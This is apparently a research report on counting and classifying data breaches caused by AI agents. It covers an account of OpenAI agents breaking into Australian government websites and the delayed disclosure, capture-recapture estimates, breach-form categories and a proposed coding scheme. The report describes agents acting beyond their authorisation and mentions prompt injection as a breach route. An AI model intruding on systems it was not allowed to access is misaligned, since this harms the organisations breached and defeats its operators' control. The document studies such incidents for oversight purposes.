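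Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the agency. At 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon, began checking it on Monday 14 September and confirmed a vulnerability the next day.

Albanese made the incident public on 23 September, during the United Nations General Assembly in New York. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". OpenAI apologized on 28 September and said it had held back in August because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026)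 reports that the company also acknowledged incidents at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department.

On 1 October OpenAI told the New South Wales government that a model had taken unpublished summary statistics from the state's fire history service, apparently also in June, and disclosed this publicly the next day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed before a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which agents did things nobody intended.

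On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They showed that the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Government staff had also worried that the company might announce it before the government was ready.

No notification to the OAIC is publicly known, and on the known facts none was required. The OAIC's *Statement on MediSecure data breach* confirms that the duty to notify applies only where personal information is involved, and aggregate statistics and file names are not personal information. If the agent had reached patient records, Services Australia would have had the duty to notify, but it did not know about the break-in for almost three months.

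It is unclear whether OpenAI would have handled a leak of patient records differently. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon told the committee staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach technical counterparts. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has complained more generally that AI companies disregard rules that already apply to them.

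Press reports can make up for late or missing breach records only if researchers read the full articles. In *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall reports Albanese's statement that the incident exposed no personal information, but the subtitle says that the agent accessed "government health care records". A researcher coding cases from headlines and subtitles alone would record this one as a breach of patients' data.

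The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, has a chapter on reporting obligations. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of them would require AI companies to tell the authorities about hacks of their systems and about behaviour outside a system's intended design. This duty could cover an intrusion like this one whether or not it involved personal data. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

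### Are agent failures reported less than others?

Some evidence suggests that organisations overlook what agents do. Services Australia missed a break-in for 83 days, and OpenAI judged the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to meet its own disclosure criterion because it "seemed consistent with public access". Both cases concern outside agents on public websites. An agent inside an organisation should be even harder to spot, since it has permission to be there and may send email under an employee's name. This is an inference; no study has compared how often organisations detect mistakes by agents and by staff.

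Poor logs can also stop a breach from being reported. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an ordinary ransomware attack on an IT supplier that had too few logs to establish which data the intruder had taken. The supplier relied on the attacker's account of the theft, and some of its customers wrongly concluded that their data were safe. An inspector told the supplier to give its customers new information, which helped them judge whether they had to report the breach.

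A company whose agent logs only "task completed" would face the same difficulty in working out which customer files the agent had opened.

Agents can leave much better evidence than people do, since nobody can replay a clerk's working day. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching a store of past runs, and by October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. But the supplier may hold the detailed record, in which case a failure gets reported only if the supplier looks for it and tells the customer.

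OpenAI took about a month to pass on what it knew, even though it was not selling anything to Services Australia. A supplier might take longer to tell a paying customer that its product had leaked the customer's files, or it might act sooner if the contract requires it. iTnews reports that Australia may give Services Australia powers to make third parties quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers. Those powers would not cover a leak of aggregate statistics.

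Novel breaches are more likely to be reported, because companies search months of old activity for similar incidents, which they don't normally do for misdirected emails. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted OpenAI's review, which led to warnings to more than 100 organisations that might otherwise have heard nothing. Anthropic, a competitor, told the Australian committee that it had searched for similar incidents involving the country's government systems and found none.

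Such attention probably favours break-ins over routine office errors, and it may fade. If companies stop looking as hard once agent incidents seem ordinary, reports could fall while the number of failures stays the same. Intrusions by the large AI companies' agents are currently more likely to come to light than ordinary break-ins of the same size, but an office agent's mistakes may well be less likely to come to light than the same mistakes by staff.

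### Estimating what nobody reported

Ecologists face a similar counting problem with fish. They catch 30 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 20, of which 6 have tags. If 30 per cent of the second catch has tags, then the 30 tagged fish are probably about 30 per cent of all the fish, so the lake holds about 100. The method is called capture-recapture:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total. Researchers could use the same method for breaches. Suppose regulators' files contain 30 notifiable agent failures from one year, press reports contain 20, and 6 appear in both. The estimate is 30 × 20 / 6 = 100. The two sources together contain 44 different cases, so about 56 failures are in neither.

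The result depends on the sources being independent, meaning that a failure in the regulators' files is as likely as any other to reach the press. The table shows how the result changes when they are not independent. In every row, the true number of failures is 100, and the sources hold 30 and 20 cases.

| Link between the sources | Cases in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100 |
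| Journalists find cases through regulators' announcements | 12 | 50 |
| Journalists mostly find cases that nobody notified | 3 | 200 |

More generally, if notification makes a failure *k* times as likely to get press coverage as failures overall, the estimate is the true number divided by *k*. In the second row, *k* is 2, so the estimate is half the true number.

The estimate can be too low even when the sources don't influence each other. Suppose that 40 of the 100 failures are conspicuous and 60 are quiet. Regulators have 24 of the conspicuous ones and 6 of the quiet ones, and the press has 16 and 4. Within each group the sources are independent, so the expected overlap is 24 × 16 / 40 = 9.6 conspicuous cases and 6 × 4 / 60 = 0.4 quiet ones, or 10 in total. The formula then gives 30 × 20 / 10 = 60, which is 40 too few. Estimating the two groups separately would fix this in theory, but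 with an expected overlap of 0.4, the quiet group will usually have no shared cases, and the formula would then divide by zero.

With only 6 shared cases, the estimate is imprecise regardless. A standard correction for small samples lowers it from 100 to 92, with a 95 per cent range of very roughly 46 to 138. If a researcher fails to recognise that an anonymous notification and a newspaper story describe the same event, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the uncorrected estimate rises to 120.

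Every case must also be able to appear in both sources. The Medicare incident belongs in a press list of agent failures, but it apparently could not have entered the OAIC's files as a notifiable breach. Researchers would have to remove such cases from the press list before calculating the estimate, or it would mix unreported breaches with events that nobody had to report.

Regulators are better placed than outsiders to try this because they can match cases confidentially. The Dutch inspectors already compare tips with notifications. In an invented example, if tips revealed 200 separate notifiable breaches and organisations had already notified 120 of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 60 per cent. At that rate, the 39,407 notified breaches would imply a total of about 65,700, assuming all 39,407 were notifiable. However, people often learn of a breach from the organisation's own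 warning letter, and an organisation that writes to its victims has usually notified the regulator too. Inspectors would need to exclude tips prompted by such letters to avoid overestimating the reporting rate.

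## How breach forms classify causes, and how agent failures could be coded

Outsiders can recognise an agent failure in a breach notification only if the person who wrote it mentioned the agent. Many regulators collect notifications through online forms with fixed answers, and much of what they publish is a count of those answers. If none of the answers mentions AI, the counts can't show which breaches involved agents, even when controllers report every breach on time and in good faith.

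### Spain's 17 categories

Spain's AEPD received 919 notifications in July 2026, 888 of them through its online form, and published counts of the answers. It uses 17 categories for the way a breach came about. Ten of them could plausibly cover a breach that involved an agent:

| How the breach came about | Notifications |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data in an information system | 497 |
| Phishing | 388 |
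| Ransomware | 117 |
| Data sent by mistake, by post or electronically | 53 |
| Technical incident | 39 |
| Data shown to the wrong person | 35 |
| Unintended publication | 21 |
| Abuse of access privileges | 14 |
| Data deleted or destroyed | 9 |
| Unauthorised modification of data | 7 |

The other seven cover lost papers, post and devices, careless disposal, spoken disclosures, and emails that reveal every recipient's address. No category mentions AI. The 17 counts add up to 1,283, so controllers can evidently choose more than one category.

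The AEPD counts breaches separately by origin and by intent, with one answer per breach for each. The breach originated inside the controller in 109 cases, inside a processor in 127 and outside both in 652. Controllers described 644 breaches as malicious and 185 as accidental, and did not know the intent behind the other 59.

Two invented breaches at a hotel show what happens to agents in these categories:

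| | Attacker's agent | Hotel's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Breaks into the booking system and changes guests' payment details | Emails one guest's invoice to another guest |
| How it came about | Unauthorised access; unauthorised modification | Data sent by mistake |
| Origin | External | Internal |
| Intent | Malicious | Accidental |
| Type of breach | Confidentiality and integrity | Confidentiality |
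| Ordinary breach with the same codes | A human intruder changes the same details | A receptionist picks the wrong address |

The codes do not distinguish either breach from a similar one that involved no agent. The AEPD announced a breach carried out by an attacker's agent in September 2026, so it must have learned of the agent's role from something other than these categories.

Prompt injection is even harder to classify. Suppose the hotel's agent sends out the guest list because a stranger hid instructions in a booking request. The hotel will report an external, malicious breach if it finds the hidden text, but an internal accident if it finds only the outgoing email. The category can therefore depend on how far the investigation has got.

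Searching the category for altered data would not help much either. In July, controllers reported an integrity breach in 40 notifications but unauthorised modification in only 7. In at least 33 notifications, therefore, they said that data had changed but chose another description of how, perhaps the way the intruder got in.

The AEPD can find patterns that its categories don't record. None of the categories mentions hotels, yet its July report opens with a warning that hotels and their booking software suppliers had contributed heavily to the recent rise in notifications. Criminals were using stolen booking details to demand payment from guests. Staff presumably noticed the pattern in the controllers' names and descriptions, and they could look for breaches involving agents in the same way.

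### The draft European template

A common form may eventually replace national ones like Spain's. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), adopted in draft on 8 June, has 126 numbered rows, made up of 26 headings and 100 fields. Many of the fields appear only after a particular earlier answer. The template does not mention AI.

Field 60, "Nature of the incident", has 25 values. Grouped by subject, they are:

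| Subject | Values in field 60 |
|---|---|
| Attacks and misuse | Phishing or social engineering; ransomware; hacking or malware; exploited vulnerability; data exfiltration; unauthorised access to IT systems; abuse of privileges by an employee |
| Data reaching the wrong people | Data sent by mistake; data displayed to the wrong recipient; lost, opened or misdelivered mail; mix-up of records; open email distribution list; unintended publication; verbal disclosure |
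| Loss and disposal | Lost or stolen device; lost or stolen paper; incorrect disposal of paper; data left on discarded equipment |
| Settings and faults | Technical malfunction; misconfiguration; incorrect access permissions |
| Changes to data | Unauthorised modification; deletion or destruction |
| Open answers | Other; to be determined |

Several of these options could describe the same mistake. A hotel whose AI agent emails an invoice to the wrong guest could choose data sent by mistake, misdelivered mail, a mix-up of records or a technical malfunction. The draft does not state whether the hotel may choose more than one.

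Field 61, "Cause of the personal data breach", has six values: internal non-malicious, internal malicious, external non-malicious, external malicious, to be determined, and unknown. These record whether the breach came from inside or outside the organisation and whether anyone meant harm, but not what went wrong. A typing error, a failed hard disk and an agent's wrong guess are all internal and non-malicious. The external non-malicious value would fit an outsider's agent that oversteps while doing a legitimate task, but the organisation it breaks into can rarely tell that the task was legitimate.

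Other parts of the template would be more useful for studying agents. Field 62 requires a free-text description, with the root cause "if possible". Field 63, also compulsory, covers the systems, software and services involved, so it could include the name of an agent product. The template also has separate fields for when the breach began, when it ended and when the controller became aware of it. Researchers could use those dates to work out which version of a model was probably in use. They could also use the names of any processors involved to link notifications from different customers of the same agent supplier.

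### Proposals to add AI and objections to length

The EDPB took comments on the draft until 5 August 2026. At least three respondents wanted it to cover AI, and each had a different kind of breach in mind.

In *Contribution to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Template*, Tfeyl (2026), a Paris lawyer and external data protection officer, proposed three new values for field 60: disclosure through an AI system's output, poisoning of or attacks on a model, and "Unauthorised access via prompt injection". Tfeyl also wanted a field to show whether the breach was a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, which would help researchers connect reports about the same event in two separate systems. None of the three values clearly covers an agent that deletes a customer database without any attack.

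An unnamed practitioner's *Public Consultation Feedback* (2026) suggested six AI contexts, including personal data in a prompt, personal data in a model's output, and an AI tool that keeps files longer than it should. Most concern what staff put into AI tools, and none covers an agent's actions. It also proposed a way to mark incidents that a controller contained before anyone gained unauthorised access. The form could then record near misses, though controllers would still have no duty to report them.

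*Response to Public Consultation* (Das, 2026) came closest to describing agents. It proposed a field for the first point at which data became usable outside the authorised setting, with separate values for AI system output and for "External tool, plugin or agent action". This would distinguish a chatbot that displays a patient's diagnosis from an agent that emails it. Das is an inventor, and the response also presents a technical design for checking data before release, which would produce the kind of evidence needed to fill in some of the proposed fields. The distinction between output and action is useful regardless of the design's merits.

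Many other commenters objected instead that the draft form was too long. Bitkom (2026), a German association of digital companies, noted that it runs to about 30 pages, while the GDPR requires only four kinds of information. DOT Europe estimated that the French, Spanish and Irish forms are about a third as long as the draft, and complained that a small firm may reach field 89, on the level of risk, before learning that it never had to notify.

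The objectors would also cut fields that could identify an agent. *Comments on the EDPB Draft Personal Data Breach Notification Template* (Bartfai, 2026) argued that the GDPR does not require controllers to describe how they discovered a breach or which systems it involved. DOT Europe added that a detailed list of systems could expose trade secrets or create a new security risk.

A practical objection, which is harder to dismiss, is Craddock's point that controllers often know little about root causes and affected systems in the first days. The Spanish figures support this, since 422 of the 730 new notifications in July (58 per cent) were preliminary. Bitkom warned that detailed questions at that stage produce answers that controllers later have to correct. An early guess about an agent could easily need such correction.

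Several critics wanted the questions spread over time. Bitkom asked for a short first notice with details to follow, but accepted that a longer form may be justified for high-risk breaches. EFDPO's *Comments on the European data Protection Board's Data Breach Notification Template* (2026), from a federation of data protection officers, proposed three layers: the legal minimum, further details where available, and later updates. The federation also warned that free text without examples would produce inconsistent answers. The law firm Pinsent Masons published a similar view from a commentator, Seinen, who wanted prominent "unknown" options and enough space for free text.

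No final version of the template seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there is still time to add AI to the form, although the pressure on the EDPB is mostly to shorten it. According to DLA Piper's *EU EDPB common template for breach notifications* (2026), national regulators would not have to adopt the template, but the firm expects most to do so. Matheson notes that the Digital Omnibus could make a common template compulsory.

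### A coding scheme for agent failures

Meanwhile, researchers can code existing notifications, decisions and press reports, as long as they apply the same questions to every record. The scheme below has seven separate axes, so a coder who knows who sent a file but not why can still record the sender.

| Axis | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Attacker's tool; own agent errs; own agent or its connections exploited; outside agent intrudes; staff paste data; no AI; unknown |
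| Degree of autonomy | A person acted; a person approved the action; a person could have stopped it; nobody was watching; unknown |
| Triggering cause | Agent's mistake or overreach; wrong or unclear instruction; planted instruction; stolen access; fault in other software or settings; human act; unknown |
| Permissions held | None; read; change or delete; send or publish; manage other users' access; unknown |
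| Type of breach | Confidentiality; integrity; availability; unknown |
| Detection | Controller; supplier; affected person; other outsider; press; agent's own report; unknown. Also the number of days from failure to discovery |
| Strength of evidence | Strong; moderate; weak; none |

For *Role*, coders choose one of the five roles from the first section, "no AI" or "unknown". If an attacker's agent plants instructions that a company's agent obeys, they choose the exploited agent, because it handled the data, and describe the attacker's agent in a note.

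*Autonomy* describes only the action that caused the breach, however independently the agent usually works. If an employee clicked "approve" on the email to the wrong guest, the value is "a person approved the action". Agents that mostly fail after a careless approval need a different remedy from agents that fail while unsupervised.

The *triggering cause* is the first event in the chain that should not have happened. Suppose an administrator accidentally gives everyone access to the payroll folder, and an agent compiling a phone list finds it and copies the salaries into the list. The trigger is the faulty setting, and the agent's overreach is recorded as a contributing cause. "Human act" covers both an attacker's order to an agent and an employee's decision to paste data into a chatbot.

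This axis also separates planted instructions from stolen passwords, which share a role although a stolen password is not an agent failure.

*Permissions* are what the agent could do just before the breach, including through an employee's account. Coders can choose more than one. An agent that breaks into someone else's system has no permissions in that system. If two agents each leak one file, but one could also have deleted the whole archive, that agent's failure deserves more attention than the leak alone would suggest.

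*Type of breach* follows the GDPR's three types, and a record can have more than one.

*Detection* covers both what revealed a failure and how long that took. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) combines the two in a single scale for failures of AI systems. It classes detection as immediate if an alert comes within minutes, delayed if discovery takes hours to days, and silent if only an audit, a complaint or a manual review reveals the failure weeks or months later. It classes 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. The scale fits poorly when a guest complains ten minutes after receiving someone else's invoice, because discovery was almost immediate but no alert went off. Recording source and delay separately avoids this problem.

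*Strength of evidence* refers to evidence of the AI's part in the breach, because the breach itself may be undisputed. Evidence is strong if logs, a forensic report or a regulator's finding document what the agent did. It is moderate if the controller or supplier describes the agent's part without such support, and weak if someone else makes the claim or the coder infers it. A policy that forbids the agent to email outsiders does not raise the grade, because it shows only what should have happened. Das similarly distinguishes having a rule from having a log that shows whether the rule worked.

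Applied to the hotel, with a few invented details added, the scheme gives these codes:

| Axis | Attacker's agent changes payment details | Hotel's agent emails the wrong guest |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Attacker's tool | Own agent errs |
| Autonomy | Nobody was watching | A person could have stopped it |
| Triggering cause | Human act | Agent's mistake |
| Permissions | None | Read; send |
| Type of breach | Confidentiality; integrity | Confidentiality |
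| Detection | Controller, after 2 days | Affected person, same day |
| Evidence | Moderate: the hotel's own account | Strong: the agent's log |

For the human intruder and the receptionist, the role would be "no AI", provided that the record rules AI out. Often it won't.

### Rules for "unknown"

Most notifications will not mention AI, and coders should code these as "unknown" by default. They should use "no AI" only if there is a clear statement that AI was not involved, or if AI could hardly have played a part, as in the theft of a paper file from a car.

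Suppose that of 888 notifications, 5 describe an agent, 40 rule one out and 843 do not indicate either way. The share that involved an agent would be between 5/888, or 0.6 per cent, and 848/888, or 95 per cent. A researcher who codes the 843 as "no AI" would report the lowest possible value, 0.6 per cent, as a finding. Dropping them gives 5/45, or 11 per cent, which is no more reliable, because controllers who mention AI at all are hardly typical.

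Unknown answers matter much less when they are rare. In the Spanish figures for July, intent was unknown in 59 of 888 cases, so the malicious share must lie between 73 and 79 per cent. That range is precise enough for most purposes.

When a record only names an AI product in a list of systems, coders should leave its role as "unknown" and put the product's name in a note, so that someone can come back to it. Hotels may list every program on an affected server, including an assistant that nobody had used that week.

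Coders should also mark whether an "unknown" cause is still under investigation. The EDPB's template makes this distinction in field 61, which has "to be determined" for incomplete notifications and "unknown" as a separate value. When an update arrives, coders should add the new value with its date and keep the old one. The records would then show how often a breach first coded as an ordinary accident is later found to involve an agent.

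### How other schemes compare

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance on agents covers much more than the agency's notification categories do. It groups agents' weak points under interaction with their surroundings, integration of services, memory and autonomy. It then separates threats that arise in authorised processing from those that come from unauthorised processing, which include prompt injection and unlawful access to an agent's memory. The agency published its July figures six months after this guidance, without any terms for agent failures.

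The seven axes also don't record whether an agent's memory contributed to a breach. The guidance lists poor separation within that memory as a threat, which might, for example, let one client's details surface in work for another. The scheme would code such a leak only as an agent's mistake. Researchers with detailed records should add memory as a subtype of that value, though the subtype would probably remain empty for ordinary notifications.

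Security specialists use VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which the telecoms company Verizon developed. VERIS records who caused an incident (the actor), what they did (the action), which system it affected (the asset), and whether confidentiality, integrity or availability suffered (the attribute). Keeping these questions separate is worth copying, and "type of breach" above is close to VERIS's attribute. But its main groups of actors are internal, external and partner, so a hotel agent's misdirected email would most naturally count as an internal error, just like the receptionist's.

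AI incident databases, unlike breach records, cover only events connected to AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on three of them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. All three collect publicly reported events in which AI caused or could have caused harm. AIAAIC records the deployer, the developer, and the system's name and purpose. The paper does not list the permissions a system held among the main fields of any of the three databases. The databases also define "harm" and "incident" differently, so their entries are not directly comparable.

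*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system, contextual and cognitive factors. For example, prompt injection is a contextual factor and misunderstanding a request is a cognitive one. Investigators would need activity logs and details of the agent's tools to apply these categories properly, and breach notifications seldom include either. The list of triggers above is coarser and loses some explanatory detail, but coders are more likely to be able to complete it from a notification.

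### Would two coders agree?

If two people code the same notification differently, the statistics partly depend on who read it. The usual check is to have two coders work independently on the same records and compare their answers. The percentage of records on which they agree can mislead because agents rarely appear in the records, so someone who codes every record as "no agent shown" will agree with a careful coder most of the time.

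Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own totals for each code but assigned the codes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 notifications and decide whether each one shows an agent's involvement:

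| | Coder B: agent | Coder B: no agent shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: agent | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Coder A: no agent shown | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 94 records, so p_o is 0.94. Chance alone would give 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, a much weaker result than 94 per cent agreement suggests. Of the 10 records that at least one coder linked to an agent, they agreed on only 4. If coder B had marked all 100 records as "no agent shown" without reading them, they would still have agreed on 93, but kappa would have been 0.

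A study should report kappa separately for each axis. Coders will probably agree on the type of breach, which controllers normally state, and disagree more about autonomy. For ordered axes, such as strength of evidence, weighted kappa treats "strong" versus "moderate" as a smaller disagreement than "strong" versus "weak". It also makes sense to report how often both coders chose "unknown", because they can agree perfectly on records that contain too little information to be useful for studying agents.

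Bajaj tested whether two people would classify real AI incidents the same way. A machine learning engineer at Meta received definitions of six failure classes and descriptions of 20 incidents, without seeing Bajaj's labels. The engineer chose the same class as Bajaj for all 20. Chance agreement was 0.21, and kappa was 1.00.

That result is encouraging but weak. Perfect agreement on 20 cases is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true agreement rate as low as 83 per cent, which would put kappa at about 0.79. The second coder had also written a related paper that Bajaj cites, so the two may have shared assumptions that other coders would not. Bajaj's incidents came from court documents, company reports and news stories, which usually explain what happened. A breach notification that consists only of "email sent to wrong recipient" gives coders much less information.

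The ambiguous cases in Bajaj's study are more instructive than the perfect score. In two incidents involving invented legal advice or citations, the mechanism and the legal consequence belonged in different classes. Both coders classified the incidents by consequence, but a third might reasonably have classified them by mechanism. With separate axes for cause and effect, coders would not have had to choose between the two.

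Written rules for borderline cases also help. Popchanovska and colleagues wrote them for classifying how organisations respond to AI incidents. Under their rules, a regulator's order and the internal changes that follow it receive different labels, and one incident can have both. A breach study would need similar rules for cases like the payroll folder that an administrator opened and an agent then copied.

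Language models could do much of the coding, since they can read thousands of notifications in many languages. Popchanovska and colleagues used one to extract organisations' responses from news articles. A different model then checked 375 of the extracted statements against the originals and rated 325 (87 per cent) as faithful. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a hedge or an attribution, and errors were concentrated in articles not written in English. Both weaknesses would matter for breach records. If a Spanish hotel writes that its supplier suspects an agent sent the file, and the model shortens this to "an agent sent the file", the data would record a suspicion as a fact. People should therefore check every record that a model links to an agent, and a random sample of the rest.

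### One box or several questions

The simplest change to a form would be to add a box marked "AI involved". It would add little to a controller's work in the first 72 hours, and regulators could use it to find the relevant files without searching thousands of descriptions.

A single box mixes all five roles, which can make its total misleading. Suppose controllers tick it 100 times in one year: 60 times for attackers' tools, 25 for staff who pasted data into chatbots and 15 for errors by their own agents. The next year they tick it 150 times: 120 for attackers' tools, 15 for pasted data and 15 for agent errors. The published total has risen by half, and newspapers would probably report that AI breaches are soaring, even though the number of agent errors has not changed.

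Controllers would also interpret the box differently. One might tick it because a phishing email read as if a chatbot had written it, while another might leave it blank after an agent's mistake because the supplier calls the product "workflow automation". A better question would be whether software that can use tools on its own carried out any step that led to the breach, answered "yes", "no" or "unknown".

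Several compulsory questions would give far better data, but would mean more work for the organisations that notify breaches. Only four of the seven axes would need new questions: role, autonomy, trigger and permissions. The EDPB's draft form already has fields for the type of breach and its discovery, and researchers can grade the evidence themselves. For Spain's 730 new notifications in July, the opening question plus four compulsory ones would have required 3,650 extra answers, nearly all about breaches that involved no agent.

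If the four questions appeared only after a "yes", and 30 controllers had answered "yes", the total would have been 850. The EDPB's draft already uses such conditional fields, and *Public Consultation Feedback* suggests them for its own additions. Controllers could answer the opening question in the first notification and the other four in an update, once they or their supplier had read the logs. That would address most of Craddock's and Bitkom's concerns about early guesses.

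Conditional questions give respondents a reason to answer "no", because it makes the form shorter. A regulator could measure the effect by following up a random sample of the "no" answers. If 2 out of 100 turned out to involve an agent, about 12 out of 600 such answers would be wrong, though a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

One opening question with four conditional ones therefore seems better than a single box or a long compulsory section. If the EDPB decides it cannot add fields, it could still add one sentence to the guidance beside field 63 to request the name of any AI agent involved and a statement of what it did. That guidance now suggests databases, accounting software and payment systems as entries.

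## What regulators publish and how agent cases can be found in it

Most regulators publish breach counts but not controllers' descriptions of what happened, even though a controller is most likely to mention an agent in those descriptions. The main exceptions are in the United States, where several state attorneys general post the letters that companies send to victims.

### From monthly totals to full letters

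| Jurisdiction | Form of publication | Main fields | Names organisations | Describes each breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Monthly totals and an interactive tool | How the breach came about, origin, intent, type of data, people affected, severity, region | No | No |
| Netherlands | Annual totals | Type of breach, sector, type of cyberattack | In a few examples | In a few examples |
| France | Annual totals and a coded dataset | Sector, intent, origin, sensitive data | No | No |
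| UK, incident dataset | Coded dataset, updated quarterly | Type of incident, sector, type of data, people affected, hours taken to report, regulator's decision | No | No |
| UK, case list | List of organisations | Reference number, sector, completion date, outcome | Yes | No |
| Australia | Totals in periodic reports | Cause, sector, people affected, time taken to detect and notify | Rarely | In a few examples |
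| US health care | List of breaches affecting 500 people or more | State, people affected, type of breach, where the data were, whether a supplier was involved | Yes | Short summary for many closed cases |
| California and some other US states | Letters to victims | Dates, what happened, data involved, company's response | Yes | Yes |

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, publishes most often. apd.cat's *The AEPD launches a tool to monitor breaches in real time* (2026) describes an interactive site where users can filter notifications by sector and date, and separate external attacks from internal accidents. The agency also plans to release open data for researchers. It still issues monthly PDFs and sometimes revises their totals slightly. For example, it changed the March 2026 total from 788 notifications to 786.

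*Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives totals and describes individual breaches, such as a care provider's loss of an unprotected USB stick with 25 years of client data. One of its three chapters is about AI and phishing. In that chapter, the regulator explains what an AI agent is and warns that agents may soon run whole phishing attacks by themselves, but it gives no count of breaches that involved AI.

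The French regulator publishes a short annual summary, CNIL's *Cybersécurité* (2026), and an open dataset of notifications on the government portal data.gouv.fr. Published totals for France differ, however. Forum INCYBER's *Baromètre des fuites de données personnelles* (2026), which draws on the open dataset, gives 8,613 notifications for September 2024 to September 2025, while the CNIL gives 6,167 for 2025. The growth rate that Digital Watch reports implies a 2024 total of about 5,630. If all these figures counted the same thing, the 11 months or so of 2024 and 2025 outside Forum INCYBER's period would average fewer than 300 notifications each. Yet Forum INCYBER's own count for the year before that period is almost 500 a month. The two sources probably count different units, so anyone who calculates a share of French breaches should state which total they used.

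The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes an incident dataset that classifies breaches without naming anyone. The ICO's *Glossary of terms* explains the dataset's fields. A second dataset, *Personal data breach cases*, names the organisations but does not record what happened to them. It also leaves out breaches that the ICO passed to its investigators, which appear in a separate dataset.

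The ICO's *Incidents reported to us and what you can do to stay secure* (2024) explains that staff assign each breach in the incident dataset the single type that fits best. They generally base the entry on the first report and do not add what they learn later. If a company discovers after three weeks that an agent sent the leaked file, the dataset will usually still describe the breach as it looked in the first few days. Some of the larger and more serious breaches are missing from the dataset because the ICO moves them to another system for review.

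Some small regulators publish details that larger ones leave out. *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, from Guernsey's ODPA, covers only 61 breaches but includes how organisations discovered them, mostly through their own employees. That detail would help show whether companies notice their agents' mistakes themselves or hear about them from customers.

The letters in the US state archives are closest to the original notifications. California requires them to have a section headed "What Happened", which a researcher can search for mentions of AI. But companies write these letters for victims, often with a lawyer's help, and may reduce a complicated failure to "an unauthorized party accessed our systems". Knowing that an agent leaked a card number does little to help a customer decide whether to cancel the card, so a letter that doesn't mention an agent is weak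 evidence that none was involved.

### What freedom-of-information requests can add

In February 2025 someone asked the ICO for more detailed data behind the incident dataset, including company names, turnover and the suspected attackers. The ICO replied in *IC-365416-J2F7* (2025) that it could not extract most of this automatically and would have to search 3,159 cases by hand. It estimated three to five minutes per case, or between 158 and 263 hours in total. UK law lets the ICO refuse requests that need more than 18 hours, which is enough time to search about 216 to 360 cases.

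Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime for ICO staff to disclose unpublished information about an identifiable business without lawful authority. A researcher asked for organisations' names to add to the incident dataset and promised to keep them confidential. The ICO refused in *IC-365425-Y0Q1* (2025) because it considers a disclosure under freedom-of-information law to be a disclosure to everyone.

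In another request, someone picked three reference numbers from the ICO's case list and asked for the text of the "what happened" box on each notification form. The ICO's *IC-427371-Y0T5* (2025) released all three descriptions and withheld nothing that fell within the request. A researcher could draw a random sample from the case list and ask for the descriptions in the same way.

It is unclear whether the ICO would do for 300 cases what it did for three. It might find that some descriptions reveal confidential business information, and checking each one takes time. Splitting the sample into several requests would not help much, because a UK authority can add up the costs of similar requests that one person makes within 60 working days. The researcher would also have to request the records promptly, since the ICO typically deletes breach records two years after closing a case.

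Asking directly for AI cases has been less successful. The ICO's log records the outcome of a request for details of breach reports relating to AI systems, ICO's *IC-476905-Y7F3* (2026), as "Request refused". Even a count can be hard to get. In the ICO's *IC-494923-K3T6* (2026), the office withheld information from someone who asked how many breaches police forces reported in 2024.

Public bodies' internal registers are a more promising source because they should include breaches below the notification threshold. The ICO released its own register for 2023 and most of 2024 on request, in *IC-344636-D6W6* (2024). A similar request to Pembrokeshire County Council in Wales, *Data Security Incidents, Personal Data Breaches and ICO Enforcement*, asked for both the incidents it had logged and the breaches it had reported, year by year from 2020. Private companies have no duty to answer such requests,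 but repeating this one at a few hundred councils, with a question about AI agents added, could produce the first systematic count of small agent errors in one sector.

### Whose breaches the records contain

Pooled European figures mostly describe Dutch breaches. Dutch organisations reported about 82 per cent of the combined 2025 total for the Netherlands, France and Spain's national regulator, mainly because they notify so many misdirected letters. Finance, public administration and health account for three quarters of the Dutch breaches.

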